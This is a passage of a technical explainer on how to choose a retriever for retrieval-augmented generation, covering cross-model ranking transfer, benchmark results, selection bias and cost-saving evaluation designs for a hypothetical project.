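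Newer tuning methods also avoid the full grid. *AutoRAG-HP* (2024) reports using about 20 per cent of the model calls a grid would need, and *IRAH* (2026) cites a method that alternates between tuning the retriever's settings and the answering model's.

Testing on a sample of the questions is even simpler. Orbach and colleagues repeated their tuning on the two largest question sets with a tenth of the questions, which cut the cost of running each combination to a tenth. The methods chose settings about as good as before on one set, but some chose worse settings on the other. For Pierhead, testing all four retrievers and the baseline on Fable with 200 of the changes would cost 19.20 dollars, but a sample of that size would again reveal only large differences.

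## Whether the best retriever for a cheap model is best for a costly one

Running the costly model with only the retriever that did best on the cheap model assumes that the same retriever would do best on both. The rest of the ranking can differ. Invented results for Pierhead show how this assumption can fail. Each figure is the percentage of changes for which the model chose the right release word.

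| Answering model | Word matching | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 62 | 70 |
| Fable | 84 | 81 |

A developer who compared the retrievers on Haiku would choose dense retrieval, run Fable with it and report 81 per cent, though Fable would have scored 84 with word matching. This could happen if word matching finds the one past entry that names Kestrel, along with four irrelevant entries that share a few common words. Haiku might copy from one of the irrelevant entries, while Fable ignores them and uses the right one. Dense retrieval might return five entries on roughly the right subject but miss the one about Kestrel.

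If *a*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) is the cheap model's accuracy with retriever *r* and *a*<sub>2</sub>(*r*) is the costly model's, the price of choosing on the cheap model is

$$\text{loss}=\max_r a_2(r)-a_2(r^*),\qquad r^*=\arg\max_r a_1(r)$$

The loss here is three points. It is zero whenever both models do best with the same retriever, even if the costly model gains much less from it. If Fable had scored 84 with word matching and 85 with dense retrieval, the advantage of dense retrieval would have shrunk from eight points to one, but it would still have been the right choice.

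### Results with the same winner

The widest comparison of costly models uses the 830 research questions also used to test agents with file commands. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran each model as an agent that wrote its own searches, once with BM25 and once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever with eight billion parameters. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table covers the seven models priced by the token.

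| Answering model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with dense retriever (%) | Cost with BM25 (dollars) | Cost with dense retriever (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 400 | 361 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 836 | 741 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 107 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 2,044 | 1,842 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 352 | 326 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 139 | 100 |
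| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 | 47 | 41 |

The dense retriever did best with all seven models, leading by 14 points with GPT-5 and 22 with Sonnet 4. Every model also made fewer searches with it, which lowered the cost. The same retriever led by 9 to 15 points with gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, in two sizes and at three levels of reasoning effort.

This is an easy test of the assumption, though, because BM25 found almost nothing relevant and would do worse than the dense retriever with nearly any model. When Chen and colleagues searched with the full question, BM25 scored 1.6 on nDCG@10 and the dense retriever scored 20.3.

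A comparison of more closely matched retrievers would be a better test, but they ran one only with cheap models. They tried five retrievers with Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, two open models with 32 billion weights. Both models were most accurate with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, followed by ReasonIR (a dense retriever trained for questions that need reasoning), two smaller versions of Qwen3-Embedding, and BM25. The retrievers' search scores followed the same order. However, the second and third retrievers were less than one question apart with Search-R1, and neither model got more than 10.4 per cent of questions right with any retriever.

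The two open models also made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than 20, so they may be poor stand-ins for it. Qwen3-32B answered 83 per cent of questions correctly when it was given the right documents directly, so its main weakness was searching. Judging by the costs in the table, running the other three retrievers with all seven paid models would have added about 11,000 dollars.

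Anand, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All!*, ran a full grid, but only with open models. They tested gpt-oss at three levels of reasoning effort, and Qwen3 and Gemma 4 with their thinking modes on and off. Each setting ran with four search pipelines:

- BM25
- a dense retriever
- the dense retriever plus a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the first results
- a version that also splits the question into sub-questions and searches for each

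On TriviaQA and two sets of questions that require combining several facts, adding the re-ranker without splitting the question gave the highest accuracy in 20 of 21 comparisons. The agreement broke down on FRAMES, a harder set of 824 questions:

| Search pipeline | Qwen3, thinking off (%) | Qwen3, thinking on (%) | Gemma 4, thinking off (%) | Gemma 4, thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
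| Dense | 14.4 | 18.9 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| Dense with re-ranker | 12.1 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 19.0 |
| Sub-questions, dense with re-ranker | 13.1 | 20.3 | 13.8 | 18.3 |

Running a model with thinking on costs more, so a researcher might well compare pipelines with thinking off and use the winner. For Qwen3 that would be plain dense retrieval, which scores 18.9 per cent with thinking on, while sub-questions score 20.3. The 1.4-point loss is about a dozen questions and could be chance. BM25 came last in every column, so the researcher would at least have been right to rule it out.

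### Changing the system around the retriever

BM25's poor results in *BrowseComp-Plus* depended on how the agent used it. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) built a new agent for the same questions. Their main changes were to tune BM25, let each search rank up to 1,000 documents instead of five, and give the model tools to page through the ranking and read whole documents.

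The tuning raised *k*<sub>1</sub> from 0.9 to 25, far above the common settings, and *b* from 0.4 to 1. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one when *k*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9, and 7.4 times as much when it is 25. Documents in this collection average more than 5,000 words, so a single occurrence is often a passing mention, and repetition is a better sign of what a document is about.

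| Agent, both with GPT-5 | Retriever | Correct (%) | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BM25, original settings | 58.3 | 400.4 |
| Original | Dense | 73.0 | 360.7 |
| Pi-Serini | BM25, tuned | 74.6 | 94.9 |
| Pi-Serini | Dense | not run | not run |

The original agent's scores are slightly higher than in the previous table of costs because Hsu and colleagues regraded its answers with the judge they used for their own. The judge is a language model that compares each answer with the correct one.

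BM25 went from 15 points behind the dense retriever to roughly level with it. The new agent leads by 1.6 points, or about 13 questions, which could easily be chance. Nobody ran the dense retriever with the new tools, and it might have gained as much from them as BM25 did. The result shows that a retriever's rank depends on the system around it, but not that BM25 is better.

The lower cost is also weak evidence about BM25. GPT-5 made 15 tool calls per question instead of 23, and in tests of the new agent with GPT-5.4, most tokens came from the cache at a discount.

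In those tests, tuning BM25's default settings was enough to raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 questions from 64 to 82 per cent. Increasing the number of ranked documents from 5 to 1,000 raised the share of relevant documents in the results from 70.5 to 95.8 per cent, but the model never looked at extracts from more than about three-quarters of the relevant documents.

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, found the same sensitivity when they tested five retrievers with two open models. On whole documents, BM25 was the worst of the five with the original settings but highly competitive with settings suited to long documents. When the researchers split the documents into passages of at most 250 words, BM25 beat the neural retrievers in most cases.

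They attribute BM25's success partly to how the models search. The models tended to write keywords and quoted phrases, as people do in a web search, whereas many neural retrievers were trained on ordinary-language questions. Rewriting the searches as questions significantly improved the neural retrievers' results. The answering model therefore directly affects how retrievers rank, since a model that writes full questions could work best with a different retriever from one that writes keywords.

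This problem affects Pierhead's ordinary prompts less. The retriever compares the new code change with stored ones, so Haiku and Fable receive the same examples. The retriever rankings for the two models can differ only because the models use those examples differently. If Pierhead let the models write their own searches, the examples could differ too.

The gap between retrievers also depends on the size of the collection. When Chen and colleagues added nearly 9.7 million web pages to the original 100,000 documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per cent with BM25 but fell from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent with the dense retriever, whose lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The larger collection gave BM25 better estimates of how rare each word is, but it exposed the dense retriever to many more plausible wrong documents.

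### One search or several

The ranking of retrievers can reverse when the method changes, even if the answering model stays the same. In *R3-RAG*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three retrievers with two open models of seven and eight billion parameters, using four methods. The simplest method searches once, using the question itself. In the other three, the model alternates between reasoning and searching. ReAct and IRCoT prompt the model to do this, while R3-RAG trains it by rewarding correct answers and relevant documents. The table shows average accuracy over two sets of questions that require several facts.

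| Method | Llama 3.1, BM25 (%) | Llama 3.1, E5 (%) | Llama 3.1, BGE (%) | Qwen2.5, BM25 (%) | Qwen2.5, E5 (%) | Qwen2.5, BGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 41.9 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 39.9 | 42.9 | 45.2 |
| ReAct | 25.8 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| IRCoT | 47.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| R3-RAG | 60.2 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 61.7 | 63.9 | 64.7 |

For both models, BGE, a dense retriever, was the best of the three retrievers with one search and with R3-RAG, and the worst with ReAct and IRCoT. The full ranking within each method was also the same for both models, except under IRCoT, where BM25 came first with one model and E5 with the other, and the gaps were less than a point.

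So a researcher could safely have chosen a retriever on one of these models and used it on the other, provided the method stayed the same. Choosing the retriever with a single search and then switching to IRCoT would have lost 15 points with Llama 3.1. This matters for costly models because teams often run them with a more elaborate method than the one they used to screen retrievers. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of price, since the two models are similar in size.

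Averages also hide differences in which retriever is better on each question set. With Qwen2.5 and ReAct, BM25 led E5 by 15.5 points on one set and trailed it by 9.6 on the other. For Pierhead, one retriever might similarly do better on changes to fares and another on changes to the documentation.

### Choosing a retriever for each question

If different questions favour different retrievers, the best retriever overall may depend on the mix of questions as well as on the model. *RAGCompass* (Six, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five retrievers and four question sets. It used Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights to answer the questions, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by word-level F1.

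No retriever led to a correct answer on 14.7 per cent of questions, and the two best retrievers scored almost the same on another 66.7 per cent. The choice of retriever clearly mattered only on the remaining 18.7 per cent, and the researchers report their main results on those questions. The best single retriever scored 0.278 on them, while picking the best retriever for each question after marking the answers would have scored 0.751.

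That upper figure is not a realistic target, because it depends on picking a retriever for each question after the answers have been marked, which rewards luck. If five retrievers each led to the right answer on a random 28 per cent of questions, at least one would do so on 81 per cent of them. The researchers' own system, which reads what each retriever found and picks one set of passages, scored 0.355. Over all questions, its advantage over the best single retriever fell from 7.7 points to 2.3.

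When Qwen2.5 replaced Llama 3.1, the best single retriever changed from SPLADE-v3, a learned form of word matching, to HippoRAG2, which links passages in a graph. This apparent failure of the assumption may be due to chance, because the retrievers performed similarly and the best one also changed between the validation and test questions with the same answering model. Both models are again small.

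Their system for picking passages learned only from Llama's answers, but it kept about 71 per cent of its advantage when used with Qwen2.5. Passages that helped one model evidently tended to help the other. Search scores were a poorer guide to which passages would help. On about 43 per cent of questions, the retriever with the best nDCG score was not the one that led to the best answer.

### The missing run without retrieval

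Even the best retriever tested can give a model worse results than no retrieval. In the R3-RAG tables, Llama 3.1 with ReAct did best with BM25, at 25.8 per cent, but the same model averaged 34.0 per cent on those question sets when it reasoned without any search.

Gemma 4's results on FRAMES are similar. It answered 18.0 per cent correctly without retrieval, more than with BM25 or plain dense retrieval in either thinking mode, and 19.0 per cent at best with the re-ranker. On F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, it scored 26.1 without retrieval, higher than with any search pipeline. Dense retrieval beat BM25 by several points, but a comparison of the retrievers alone would not show that both lowered the score.

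Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, build the comparison into their definition of usefulness. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the quality of the answer without retrieved text and *P<sub>k</sub>* its quality with *k* retrieved documents, the usefulness of those documents is

$$U=\frac{P_k-P_0}{P_0}$$

A negative value means the documents did harm. For Gemma with thinking on, the formula gives −0.37 for BM25, −0.02 for dense retrieval and 0.06 with the re-ranker. In Tian and colleagues' own tests with a small Llama model, more relevant documents were only slightly more useful, and the link between relevance and usefulness weakened as the prompt included more documents.

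The costly model's gain can't be inferred from the cheap model's, particularly because gains from retrieval vary with the model's size and the measure used. Suppose examples raise Haiku from 40 to 70 per cent on Pierhead's changes, and Fable scores 81 per cent with the same examples. If Fable would have scored 60 without them, they added 21 points. If it would have scored 83, they lowered its accuracy by two points and also cost Pierhead money. Running Fable without examples on all 2,000 changes would show whether they help, and costs 12.80 dollars.

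A test on a cheap model may not even show whether a costly one should search at all. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* measured models' errors in forecasting benchmark scores. Searching the literature reduced GPT-5's average error from 14.7 to 14.0 points but increased Qwen3-32B's from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 made about three searches per forecast and Qwen3-32B fewer than one. A team that tested search only on Qwen3-32B would have dropped it, even though it helped GPT-5. Both models used the same retriever, so the result doesn't show which retriever is best for either.

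Neither *BrowseComp-Plus* nor the Pi-Serini comparison reports GPT-5's score without search, so their results cannot show how much search contributed to the 70 per cent or more of the questions that GPT-5 got right. It probably contributed most of that score, since the questions ask for information that is hard to find.

### Picking the winner on the test questions

The luck that inflates the best of several scores matters more when the test is small. Suppose a team tests four equally good retrievers, each with a long-run accuracy of 60 per cent, on 500 items. If the retrievers' errors are independent, the winner's expected score is about

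$$p+c_r\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of items. The constant *c<sub>r</sub>* is the average value of the largest of *r* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two retrievers, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The square root here is 2.2 points, so the best of four looks about 2.3 points too good and the best of ten about 3.4.

Real retrievers' errors are correlated, because some items are hard or easy whatever the prompt contains. If each pair of the four retrievers led to different verdicts on only a fifth of the items, the inflation would fall to about 1.5 points. That is still larger than many of the differences between retrievers in published tables.

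Choosing a retriever on the cheap model can also distort that model's comparison with the costly one. If Haiku's reported score is the best of four and Fable's comes from a single run with the same retriever, luck raises Haiku's score more, and the gap between the models looks smaller than it is. Some of the luck may carry over to Fable if it answers the same items, because a retriever that happened to find unusually good examples for them gives the same examples to both models.

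Choosing a retriever on items kept out of the final test avoids both problems. Hsu and colleagues tuned BM25 on 100 questions sampled from the benchmark but reported results on all 830. The effect is probably small, since those 100 questions are 12 per cent of the total. But if tuning had raised accuracy on them by an extra ten points, the overall score would have risen by 1.2 points, which is most of the 1.6-point lead over the older dense run. Reporting results on the other 730 questions alone would have removed this doubt without extra work.

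Using a second set removes the bias from the winner's score, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen retriever is the best one. If two retrievers are nearly equal, a team will often choose the slightly worse one, but the mistake then makes little difference to performance.

### Cheaper designs

A team can check the costly model's ranking without running every retriever on every item. The number of items it needs depends on how often two retrievers lead to different verdicts. If they do so on a share *d* of the items, and their accuracies are close, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between them is about

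$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

A *d* of 0.2 is plausible for Pierhead, because the best retriever clearly mattered on about 19 per cent of the questions in *RAGCompass*. The margin is then 6 points with 200 changes, 4 with 500 and 2 with all 2,000.

The table applies this to the four retrievers at Fable's prices. One change costs 2.24 cents with five examples and 0.64 cents with none. Running the whole grid on Haiku first adds $2.40 to any row.

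| Design | What Fable runs | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's winner only | Haiku's winner and no retrieval on 2,000 changes | 57.60 |
| Dropping losers in rounds | Four retrievers on 250 changes, the best two on another 500, then the winner and no retrieval on the last 1,250 | 80.80 |
| Shared subset | Four retrievers and no retrieval on 500 changes, then the winner and no retrieval on the other 1,500 | 91.20 |
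| Haiku's best two | Two retrievers and no retrieval on 2,000 changes | 102.40 |
| Full grid | Four retrievers and no retrieval on 2,000 changes | 192.00 |

With the shared subset, Pierhead runs Haiku and Fable with every retriever on the same 500 changes, so it can see whether the two models agree. It chooses Fable's retriever from those results and reports the score on the other 1,500 changes, which played no part in the choice. If one retriever is truly four points better than three equal rivals, and *d* is 0.2, this design picks the wrong one about 6 per cent of the time.

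Dropping the weakest retrievers in rounds reduces spending on those that are clearly bad. Under the same assumption, the best retriever has about a one in 20 chance of missing the top two after the first 250 changes. Pierhead can then combine the results of the first and second rounds to separate the remaining pair fairly reliably. The score from the last 1,250 changes is free of selection bias. However, Fable's results for the dropped retrievers come from only 250 changes, too few to rank all four usefully.

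Running the two retrievers that did best with Haiku on everything compares them most precisely, with a margin of about two points. It protects against the top two narrowly swapping places with Fable, but not against missing a retriever that ranked third or fourth with Haiku and would have ranked first with Fable. It also leaves a small selection bias, at most about 0.4 points if the two are equally good, unless Pierhead sets some changes aside.

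The developers should draw each subset at random from the 2,000 changes. If they used the oldest 250 for the first round, they might eliminate the best retriever in favor of one suited to an earlier phase of the project. They can save a little more by comparing prompts before running anything and using one answer from Fable for both retrievers when they return the same five entries in the same order, since the prompts would be identical.

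For Pierhead, the shared subset costs 33.60 dollars more than relying on the retriever that won with Haiku, roughly the cost of an hour of a developer's time. A subset saves much more with agents. Chen and colleagues' two GPT-5 runs cost 761 dollars. Running both on a random 200 of the 830 questions would have cost about 183 dollars. The margin of error would have been roughly nine points even if the errors were independent, small enough to detect a 14-point lead. With Claude Opus 4, running all five retrievers on those 200 questions would have cost about 2,300 dollars, while the full runs of just two cost 3,886 dollars.

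*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* cites several methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it. These methods could further reduce the number of questions, but one that predicts a model's overall score well may still be too imprecise to distinguish two retrievers whose scores differ by a point or two.
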